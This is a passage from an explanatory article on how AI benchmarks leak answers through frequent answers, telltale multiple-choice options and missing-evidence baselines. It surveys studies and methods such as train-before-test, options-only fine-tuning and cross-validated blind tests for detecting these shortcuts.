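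An ideal study of answer priors would test one model zero-shot, fine-tune it, and test it again on questions with different frequent answers. Such comparisons are rare, and the closest recent one, also by Wu and colleagues, is about memorized mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with correct, random or inverted rewards, and tested it on MATH-500 and on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, but only correct rewards steadily raised its score on the new problems.

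*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points in the original experiment, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct or common, so the model can't have learned the answer prior or any new mathematics from them, and whatever raised its score was already in the model.

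Researchers disagree about what the random rewards brought out. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorized test problems. Others point to a habit of reasoning in computer code that helps with mathematics, or to the strength of the starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family improved too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that random rewards can make an existing ability more usable. Its experiments replaced the training problems with random text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a math problem. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. Whether the model relied on memory or reasoning, its zero-shot score didn't show everything it could already produce.

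Multimodal benchmarks, or at least their patterns, have leaked too. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt significantly raised the accuracy of several leading models. They suggest that the models had learned the structure of public training sets, and some test questions, during pretraining. The name might also just help a model give answers in the expected form, which would be another example of the format effect. Repeating the experiment with a lenient scoring program would help distinguish between these explanations.

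The same researchers tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without fine-tuning the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when they received no images or video. Random guessing explains part of this, since a model that scores 60% on four-option questions would keep 42% of its score by guessing. But the figures are too high to assume that a zero-shot model is using the image. A zero-shot blind test can also miss patterns that a model could easily learn from training questions, so two benchmarks can look alike in the test even if only one has such patterns.

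### Giving every model the same practice

These problems have led some researchers to conclude that fair comparison requires more fine-tuning. Developers differ in how much they prepare models for popular tasks, and outsiders can't detect or prevent it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) therefore propose giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing it. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

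Researchers examined 56 models that developers had presented as pretrained only. For the same computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice questions, both differences fell to about half a point.

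To try to create the difference deliberately, researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gave those models a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all the older models then reduced both leads to 0.6 points.

On MMLU, the newer models' advantage seems to have come from training on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers hid the options and checked which answer each model rated the most likely continuation of the question, the advantage shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense that usually hides the options, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual version but led by 11.4 points when the options were visible. Memorized questions can't easily explain an advantage that depends on whether the options are shown.

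Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. With ordinary zero-shot testing, benchmarks often ranked the models differently, and the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two benchmarks was 0.52. Fine-tuning the models on each benchmark's training questions raised the average to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. A model's ranking on one task then better predicts its ranking on others, which helps anyone choosing a model to adapt. They present scores after fine-tuning as a measure of a model's potential, to be used alongside zero-shot scores.

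### Does equal practice equalize the shortcut?

If every model learns equally well which answers are frequent, fine-tuning them equally gives a fair ranking, although it inflates their scores and makes the differences in skill look smaller than they are.

Models fine-tuned on the same questions can still differ in how well they learn the frequent answers. Suppose one such model solves 40% of the questions in the five-answer example above and guesses the rest at random, with a 20% chance of being right. It scores 52%. Another solves only 30% but has learned the frequent answers, so 52% of its guesses are right and it scores 66.4%. The second model ranks higher even though it solves fewer questions. Zero-shot testing would have ranked them correctly if neither had learned the frequencies and both had used the right format.

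The better agreement between rankings doesn't settle which case is typical. Fine-tuning may remove differences in preparation and reveal a common underlying skill, or some models may be better at picking up any regularity in training data, including shortcuts, and so do well on every benchmark after fine-tuning. The 24 benchmarks include MNLI and the Quora question pairs, where RoBERTa had learned to rely on word overlap.

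Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt offer evidence that fine-tuning didn't create the rankings. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the models by how well each predicted ordinary text from 2025. For models without earlier instruction training, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. But a better language model is probably better at learning both skills and shortcuts, so the benchmark rankings could reflect either.

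A more direct check would be to train models without the evidence, which the main experiments don't do. BoolQ, one of the benchmarks, asks yes/no questions about a passage. Researchers could fine-tune a second copy of each model without the passages and see whether the models that score highest with the passages also gain the most from them. If the top models lead by just as much without the passages, the ranking mainly reflects something other than reading.

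The choice of practice questions also matters. For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 training questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, which can teach a model to choose among options but little about which answers are frequent in MMLU. Training on the same questions also cut the newer models' lead on HellaSwag from 11.4 points to 0.9. It therefore seems possible to give models equal practice with the format without training them on the benchmark's own answers. Fine-tuning on each benchmark's own training set, as in the larger study, teaches models which answers are frequent as well as giving them practice.

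If researchers use other practice data, scores depend on which data they choose. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematics collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

One proposed method needs only one solved example. The model first trains on that example to learn the format, and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. It produces several answers to each question, and training rewards those that match the most common one. Published scores for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27 points above the original model's. After every model, including the original, had gone through this procedure, the lead almost disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of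 a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

This procedure never reveals the benchmark's answer frequencies beyond the single example, but it can strengthen a model's existing tendencies. If a model guesses "2" for most videos, "2" will usually be its most common answer and training will reward it. That matters little for mathematics problems with varied answers, but on a counting benchmark where "2" is usually correct, the model would gain points without counting any better. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half. The scores were almost identical. But a random half has the same frequent answers, so this check couldn't detect a learned preference for them.

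A practice set in which every answer is equally common would not teach a model to favor one answer overall. It could still teach patterns that depend on the object in the question, such as the usual height of a dishwasher.

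## Multiple-choice options that give the answer away

A model can use the answer prior whether or not a question lists possible answers. If "2" is correct for over half of the counting questions, the model can pick "2" whenever it is one of the options. A list also lets the model compare the options, and correct options may look different from wrong ones.

For example, one chemistry question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen expands. Nine of its ten options are numbers with a unit, such as "2.3 J/K", and the correct one is just "0". A model can answer correctly by picking the only option without a unit, even if "0" is rarely correct in other questions.

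Options can give the answer away even when no answer is more frequent than the others, and some answers can be more frequent even when the options give nothing away. Suppose a quiz has 1,000 four-option questions, each with a different correct answer, so the answer prior doesn't help. If the correct option is the longest one in 600 questions, a model that always chooses the longest option still scores 60%. In a counting test where every question has the options 1, 2, 3 and 4, the options can't give anything away because they never change, but a model can do well by always choosing "2" if that is the most frequent answer.

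Shuffling the options doesn't help, because the longest option is still the longest wherever it appears.

### Training on the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can pick the correct option without seeing the question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for this task, using a benchmark's own training questions if there were any. Otherwise they trained it on a random half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

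| Benchmark | Subject | Random guessing | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | Common sense | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |

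The last column is the chance-adjusted accuracy described earlier. On MMMU-Pro, the model got half of the answers right when given neither the image nor the question.

Another model might find clues that Qwen3-4B missed, so these scores are a minimum for what the options make possible. They don't show which clues the model used. It could have learned which answers are frequent, what correct options look like, or both, and it could also have used general knowledge. DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored about the same on TruthfulQA v2 and MMLU, so the clues there probably don't require much knowledge. (It failed to learn anything from the ten-option benchmarks.)

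Given the options from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when it was only prompted and 41% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lets a model learn the peculiarities of a particular benchmark, whereas a prompted model has to rely on the knowledge and test-taking habits it already has.

A prompted model's low score on the options alone is poor evidence that they are free of clues. Prompted models do worse on the options alone in GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, than in HellaSwag itself. After fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag from the options alone.

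### Wrong options written by machines

MMLU's questions come from exams written for people. To make MMLU-Pro harder than MMLU, its designers had GPT-4 Turbo write more wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This lowered the random-guessing score from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Chandak and colleagues also tested a remake of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options. The options-only score on that version was 61%.

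One likely reason the options give the answer away is that people and machines write differently. If a person wrote the correct option and a machine wrote the wrong ones, a model can pick the correct one by recognizing human writing. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found an extreme case in HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs accurate answers with false ones written by a language model. The false answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones. A simple classifier that used only features such as length, and never saw the question, would rank the accurate answer above a false one about 97% of the time.

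This can't explain the remake of MMLU, where a machine wrote everything. It may have put more detail into the correct options, which it could draw from a source document, than into the wrong ones, which it had to invent.

Machine-written wrong options can also be implausible or actually correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules for writing exams. By this check, 17% of MMLU-Pro questions had implausible wrong options, compared with 7% in MMLU, and 22% had more than one correct answer, compared with 10%. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option.

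### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The designers mainly intended models to answer in their own words. They wrote several versions of each right and wrong answer so that graders would recognize different phrasings.

They also made a multiple-choice version from these answers. Originally, the model rated each answer without being shown the others. Other researchers later began showing all the options at once, so the model could compare them.

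*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that many of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions can be answered by picking the odd one out. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. The wrong options are that you will die, drown, fall in love with yourself, or fall in the lake (in two different wordings). The correct option, that nothing will happen, is the odd one out. Always choosing the odd one out scored 73% on a sample of 256 questions, compared with 22% for random guessing.

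The two wordings of "fall in the lake" allow a second trick. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct answer. Turner and Kurzeja calculated that someone using both tricks could score 79.6% without seeing the question. Their program, which used a language model to apply the tricks, scored about 67%.

TruthfulQA's designers quickly released a version with only two options per question. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) say they picked the wrong option by hand and kept it similar to the correct one in format and length where possible. They also argue that past scores are probably valid, because nearly all models did better on the new version than on the old one. If the extra options had given the answer away, strong models should have done better on the old version.

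That argument is evidence against heavy use of the tricks but not against moderate use. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and guesses the rest at random. It would score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the new one, which has two options. If it used the odd-one-out rule to guess on the old version and 73% of those guesses were right, it would score 89% there, higher than on the new version. But if only 45% were right, it would score 78%, so the rule would add nine points and the model would still do better on the new version.

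The new version has its own clues, as the 83% from Chandak and colleagues shows. To look for simple ones, Namjoo and colleagues gave a basic statistical classifier six facts about each answer, such as its length, how many negations it contains and how much it hedges. The classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false without the question, and the negation count helped most.

According to the project's summary page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Choosing the option that opens with a negation, and guessing if neither or both do, would score about 60%. The wording of the options is hard to separate from the answer prior here, because the questions are about popular misconceptions and "no" is often the right answer. A model can learn that from the benchmark without knowing any of the facts.

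### A test of dangerous knowledge

To argue that a model is safe, a developer may cite a high score on TruthfulQA as evidence that it is truthful, or a low score on a test of dangerous biology as evidence that it couldn't help someone make a weapon. Clues in the options tend to raise both scores, so they make the model look safer than it is on the first test and more dangerous than it is on the second.

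O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) faced the second problem in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dangerous biology from a model's pretraining data and wanted to know whether the model was ignorant of it. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. They found that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scored 46%, nearly as high as the 52.8% scored by their model trained on unfiltered data.

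They then gave three other language models the options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868. The table shows the accuracy of their own models, which were given the questions.

| Training data | All questions | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
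| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

A model trained on filtered data still scores well enough on the full test to appear knowledgeable, but when the questions whose options give the answer away are removed, its score is much closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version with no visible options. The prompt contains only the question, and a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers. The answer with the highest probability, corrected for length, counts as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that don't make sense without the options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C". On the other 1,076, the filtered models scored at about chance, which is stronger evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

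A model that has learned the biology may also score low because it is bad at multiple-choice tests. Filtering might have removed exam-style text along with the biology. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice items from another source. Both gained only about two points on the 868 questions, so too little training on multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the filtered model's low score.

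The strong filter cut accuracy above chance by about half on both the 405 removed questions, from 48 points to 24, and the remaining ones. So even though other models could answer the removed questions from the options alone, the unfiltered model must have been using biology on many of them, not just spotting the longest option.

### Guessing the question from the options

Some options-only scores are less worrying, because the model may have worked out the question and used knowledge to answer it. Suppose the options are a soda can, a styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can because it is the easiest of the four to recycle.

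BenchMarker tries to tell these cases apart. It gives only the options to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and asks each model to choose an answer and guess the missing question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. A question counts as having a shortcut only if the models' majority vote is correct and their guess at the question is wrong. The best judge model agreed with human labels 82% of the time on a sample.

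| Benchmark | Correct from the options alone | Counted as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC (school science) | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 27% | 10% |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that high options-only accuracy overstates the problem. (The 83% for TruthfulQA matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. BenchMarker didn't fine-tune its models, and it seems to have used the original version with more than two options.)

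The 6% figure for TruthfulQA is probably too low. Many of its options repeat the question. For example, the correct answer about the lake mentions staring at your reflection. Any competent model can infer the question from such options and still pick the answer because it is the odd one out. BenchMarker wouldn't count this as a shortcut, even though Turner and Kurzeja had shown that picking the odd one out works on most of the questions they examined.

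Some of the other figures may be too high, because BenchMarker also counts lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right about 16% of the time.

BenchMarker uses a prompted model, so it also can't detect clues that a model would learn only from the benchmark's own training questions, such as the longest option usually being correct. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Chandak and colleagues. Strong models may often answer from the options by reasoning sensibly, but fine-tuning could still teach them much cruder methods.

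### Using each correct answer as a wrong one

One way to remove clues from the options is to use the same texts as both right and wrong answers. VCR, a 2019 benchmark of questions about film scenes, reuses each correct answer as a wrong option for three other questions. Each answer therefore appears four times and is correct once, so its length or style alone cannot indicate whether it is correct.

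It is hard to find wrong options that fit the question without also being correct. If they fit poorly, a model can get the right answer by choosing the option that mentions the same things as the question. The VCR designers used language models to find suitable wrong options.

Reuse also removes the advantage of frequent answers, but only if no answer is too frequent. Suppose each question has k options and an answer is correct for a share p of the questions. Reuse requires that answer to appear as a wrong option in a share (k − 1)p of the questions, but it can be wrong only in the remaining 1 − p. So (k − 1)p can't exceed 1 − p, and p can't exceed 1/k. With four options, the limit is 25%. If "2" is correct for 55 of 100 counting questions, it would have to be a wrong option 165 times, but it can be one in only the other 45 questions.

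*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a related method called answer pooling, in which several questions share one larger set of options. On the reading test RACE, each pool has 16 options for four questions. A model that could recognize every correct answer by its style, but had to guess which question it belonged to, would score 100% on the ordinary test and only 25% on average with pooling. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 96.3% to 92.9% with pooling, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B fell from 91.8% to 76.8%. These drops don't measure reliance on style, because a lucky guess is also much less likely with 16 options than with four.

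### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options altogether. In their method, answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the correct one. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, because it is given the correct answer.

They tested the method on difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can reliably check. They measured agreement with this program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement expected by chance.

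| Scoring method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable of the listed answers | 0.07 |

Multiple choice did badly mainly because models got credit for problems they couldn't solve without the options. The kind of test in the last row, which O'Brien and colleagues used as their version without visible options, did worst here, so their result warrants some caution. But picking the most probable answer may suit factual recall better than mathematics, where a model usually needs to work through several steps.

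On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, removing the answer options lowered scores by more than 20 points and changed the ranking of the models. Some of that drop comes from the loss of lucky guesses. A model that can solve 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest would score about 70% with the options and 60% without them.

Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", can't be answered without their options. Others have several good answers once the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for these reasons, and the remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics. The researchers also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or a response that gave several answers at once.

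Removing the options removes the clues they contain, but some answers are still correct more often than others. VSI-Bench's counting questions and the original VQA questions have no options, and frequent answers still score well on both. When the picture shows a tennis match, a matcher would accept "tennis" from a model that answered without using the picture. Designers who switch to free-form answers still need to check how often each answer is correct.

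## How designers test a benchmark for answer shortcuts

Designers can look for clues like these before they release a benchmark. The table lists five common checks, from easiest to strongest, each of which can reveal something that the easier ones miss. It also gives VSI-Bench scores for rules and models that had no video.

| Check | What it adds | VSI-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | Points from random guessing | Undefined for numerical answers |
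| Frequency baseline | Points from always giving the most common answers | 34.0 |
| Prompted blind model | General knowledge and clues in the wording | 24.7 |
| Blind model fine-tuned on training questions | Patterns that the training and test questions share | 44.7 |
| Blind model cross-validated on the test questions | Patterns peculiar to the test questions | 42.7 |

LLaVA-Video-7B scored the 44.7 after blind testing, and the other two model scores come from Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little. But the prompted model scored nine points below the frequency baseline. A designer who only prompted a model would conclude that VSI-Bench is very hard to answer without the video.

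### Chance and frequency come first

A blind score means little until the designer knows what guessing would earn. Ye and colleagues tested a model with 3 billion parameters on BLINK and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, two benchmarks of questions about images. Without the images, it kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, so the two benchmarks look equally easy to answer blind. The researchers then subtracted the random-guessing score c from both accuracies:

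retention = (blind accuracy − c) / (sighted accuracy − c)

Correcting for random guessing gave 27% for BLINK and 66% for MathVerse. This correction can be large. For example, if a model scores 48% with the images and 40% without them, it keeps 83% of its accuracy (40/48) when the images are removed. But if random guessing scores 37%, the model keeps only 27% of its lead over guessing (3/11).

Uniform random guessing is too low a baseline when one answer is much more common than the others. In *GroundBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell what actions an object allows, every question in one group had the same correct answer. The frequency baseline for that group was 100%, so a blind test couldn't have distinguished a model that used the images from one that always gave that answer.

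### Prompting a model without the evidence

A prompted blind model can use general knowledge, which a table of common answers lacks. Brown and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, without seeing the images, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images.

Designers need more than one run to identify which questions a model can answer without the visual input. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. Most of the passes were correct guesses between two possible answers, so a designer who removed all 67 tasks would mainly be removing ones the model had passed by luck.

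Chance also affects tests that ask models the same question with and without its image. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that seemed to require the image. On 20.2% of the 1,500 questions, the models were right equally often with and without it. The researchers then shuffled the results without images among the questions, so that any remaining matches were coincidences, and 17.0% still matched on average. The 3.2 points beyond chance came mostly from mathematics and science questions, where general knowledge could plausibly replace the image. A match also doesn't show that the text gives the answer away, since on more than half of the matching questions all three models were wrong both with and without the image.

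Blind scores also depend on how often a model gives an answer. Without the images, GPT-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the MMStar questions, compared with 1.1% for the smaller Ristretto-3B. If those responses count as wrong, MMStar seems much less vulnerable to shortcuts when the designer tests it with GPT-5-nano than with Ristretto-3B.

### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues found that a model can score lower when it is told that the image is missing and asked to guess. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images, using two prompts. The first didn't mention the missing images, and the second added that the image had been removed and asked for the model's best guess and its reason. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. With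 the first prompt, it answered about 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 76% when it had the images.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but when it assumes there is an image, it describes an imaginary one and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, and the added instruction also asked the model for a reason, so it changed two things at once. But their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the explanation. Developers test their models with the ordinary prompt, so a blind test that uses a different one can underestimate how many points the models earn without the image.

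Permission to guess can raise the score of a model that refuses to answer. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, GPT-5 refused to answer 260 questions whose images the researchers had removed. When they allowed it to guess, it answered 250 and got 25.0% right, slightly above the 20% expected from chance. But many models rarely object to a missing image. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions without the images, and only 9.2% of responses said a necessary image was missing.

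The same instruction may affect different models in opposite ways. Asadi and colleagues found that telling leading models to rely on the visual evidence made most of them describe nonexistent images more often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found the opposite effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, although that model received a black image rather than no image. Designers should therefore try more than one prompt, count refusals separately, and treat the highest blind score as the best available estimate of what models can answer without the evidence.

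### Hypothesis-only baselines

No prompt can reveal patterns that a model would have to learn from the benchmark's own questions. In 2018, two groups showed how much a trained blind model can find in datasets for natural language inference, such as SNLI. The task in these datasets is to classify whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Researchers train and test a hypothesis-only baseline on the hypothesis alone. If the task requires both sentences, this model should do no better than always giving the most common label.

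In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a simple classifier that considers only which words and word pairs a sentence contains. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI (also called MNLI), the figures were about 53% and 35%. The labels in both datasets are almost equally common, so checking how well the most common label scores had not revealed the problem.

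SNLI's designers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers seem to have fallen into habits. They often wrote the false sentence by saying that the person was asleep or that nobody was there, and the one that might be true by adding a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (might be true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). In SNLI itself, words such as "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true sentence.

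Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it clearly beat the baseline of always giving the most common label. This comparison matters because a high score can reflect label frequency alone. On a dataset about adding adjectives to sentences, the network scored 85.3%, exactly as that baseline would.

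On another dataset, which covers properties such as whether someone was aware of an event, the network scored 86.6%, while the best published model that had read both sentences scored 80.6%. Some of this success came from ordinary knowledge, since a model can predict that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. A hypothesis-only score therefore reflects both general knowledge and patterns learned from the dataset. Poliak and colleagues recommended that designers report this baseline with every new dataset of this kind.

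Removing the evidence only for the test can hide clues that a model could learn, as with LEO and its 3D scans. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that three language models, including BERT, scored about 35% when they were trained on complete MultiNLI pairs and tested without the premises. Always choosing the most common label would have given the same score. If this had been the only test, the hypotheses would have seemed free of clues, but the much simpler classifier had reached 53% after training on them.

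### Training on one part of the test set and scoring the rest

A hypothesis-only baseline requires training questions, which many recent benchmarks don't have. Even if a training set exists, it may lack patterns that are peculiar to the test questions, such as those that reviewers introduce when they remove some questions and keep others. Brown and colleagues therefore train the blind model on the test questions themselves. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, works as follows:

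1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds. For VSI-Bench, each fold has 1,026 questions.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B on four of the folds, using only the text of the questions, any options and the correct answers.
3. Test the fine-tuned model on the remaining fold. On a multiple-choice question, its score is the probability it gives to the correct option. On a numerical question, it is the mean relative accuracy of its answer.
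4. Repeat this with a fresh copy of Qwen2-7B until every fold has been the test fold once.
5. Average the scores of all the questions.
6. Subtract the score that Qwen2-7B gets on the same questions before any fine-tuning.

This rotation, called cross-validation, gives every question a score from a model that never trained on that question. Brown and colleagues call this the bias score, s(x). A high value suggests that a model can answer the question without the evidence.

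Subtracting the zero-shot score helps separate what the model already knew from the patterns it learned from the benchmark. Suppose two multiple-choice questions both have a bias score of 0.70. One asks how tall a refrigerator is, and the original model already gave the correct option a probability of 0.65. The other asks which object appears first in a video, and the original model gave the correct option a probability of 0.25. Training added 0.05 to the first score and 0.45 to the second, so the benchmark's patterns mainly help with the second question.

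The whole procedure took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on a single high-end chip. The table shows the results for five benchmarks. (The gains come from unrounded scores.)

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
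| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which both use question templates. On VSI-Bench's numerical questions, the score rose from 24.0 to 46.0. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score about 38, so learning these answers could account for more than half of the gain. The rest probably comes from finer patterns, such as the usual size of each object.

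Some of the gain on CV-Bench might have come from learning the answer format. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and the scoring program picked an option at random. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points. Brown and colleagues report the smaller figure to avoid counting better formatting as a shortcut.

On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing, although GPT-4o could answer half of the multiple-choice questions blind. Models probably answer those questions mainly from knowledge they gained in pretraining. (With ordinary accuracy in place of probabilities, the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points, so it may not be completely free of learnable patterns.)

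### Why two benchmarks can look alike until a model trains on them

A blind test that only prompts the model can't distinguish MMStar from the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench. Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the VSI-Bench questions, both close to random guessing. After training, Qwen2-7B gained 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

The zero-shot scores on MMStar and VSI-Bench were low for different reasons. MMStar's designers had discarded the candidate questions that language models could answer without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand. VSI-Bench's designers hadn't filtered their questions this way, but the questions are about particular rooms, so a model can't use general knowledge to work out whether the lamp or the door appears first in a video. However, the templates and the choice of rooms made some answers more likely than others, and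 a model can learn which ones from a few thousand examples.

### Questions about the same room

Random folds can make a benchmark look more predictable than it would be for a model trained on other rooms. VSI-Bench has about 18 questions for each video, so a model tested on one question will usually have trained on several others about the same video. If one of those reveals that the door appears before the lamp, the model can use this to answer the test question about the order of objects.

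To prevent this, researchers can put all the questions about a room in the same fold. When Brown and colleagues did so, Qwen2-7B's gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned also applied to new rooms. They recommend reporting both results, since random folds reveal connections between questions that grouped folds hide.

### A simpler model that shows which clues it uses

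A designer can't tell from a language model's score what to fix, so Brown and colleagues repeat the test with the kind of random forest that predicted object sizes without the video. Its features include the object in the question, the number of options, and how often each object was the correct answer in the training folds. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and researchers can measure how much each feature contributes. On questions about object size, nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object, so a designer would know to include objects whose sizes vary more.

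The forest scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench with random folds and 38.8 with grouped folds, compared with 34.0 for the frequency baseline. The score was lower with grouped folds mostly because the forest did worse on questions about order of appearance. The main drawback of this method is that someone has to write suitable features for every new benchmark.

Handwritten features can also leak the answer. Suppose a question asks whether the lamp, the door, the bed or the desk is closest to the sofa. A designer can legitimately count how often each of the four was correct in the training folds. But a carelessly written program might look up the correct answer to this question, say the lamp, and record only how often the lamp was correct. That number depends on the answer the forest is supposed to predict. Brown and colleagues excluded several features of this kind from their published scores.

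One suggested way to find features that depend on the correct answers is to shuffle those answers in the test fold and calculate the fold's features again. If a feature's value changes, the designer should remove that feature.

### Isn't this training on the test set?

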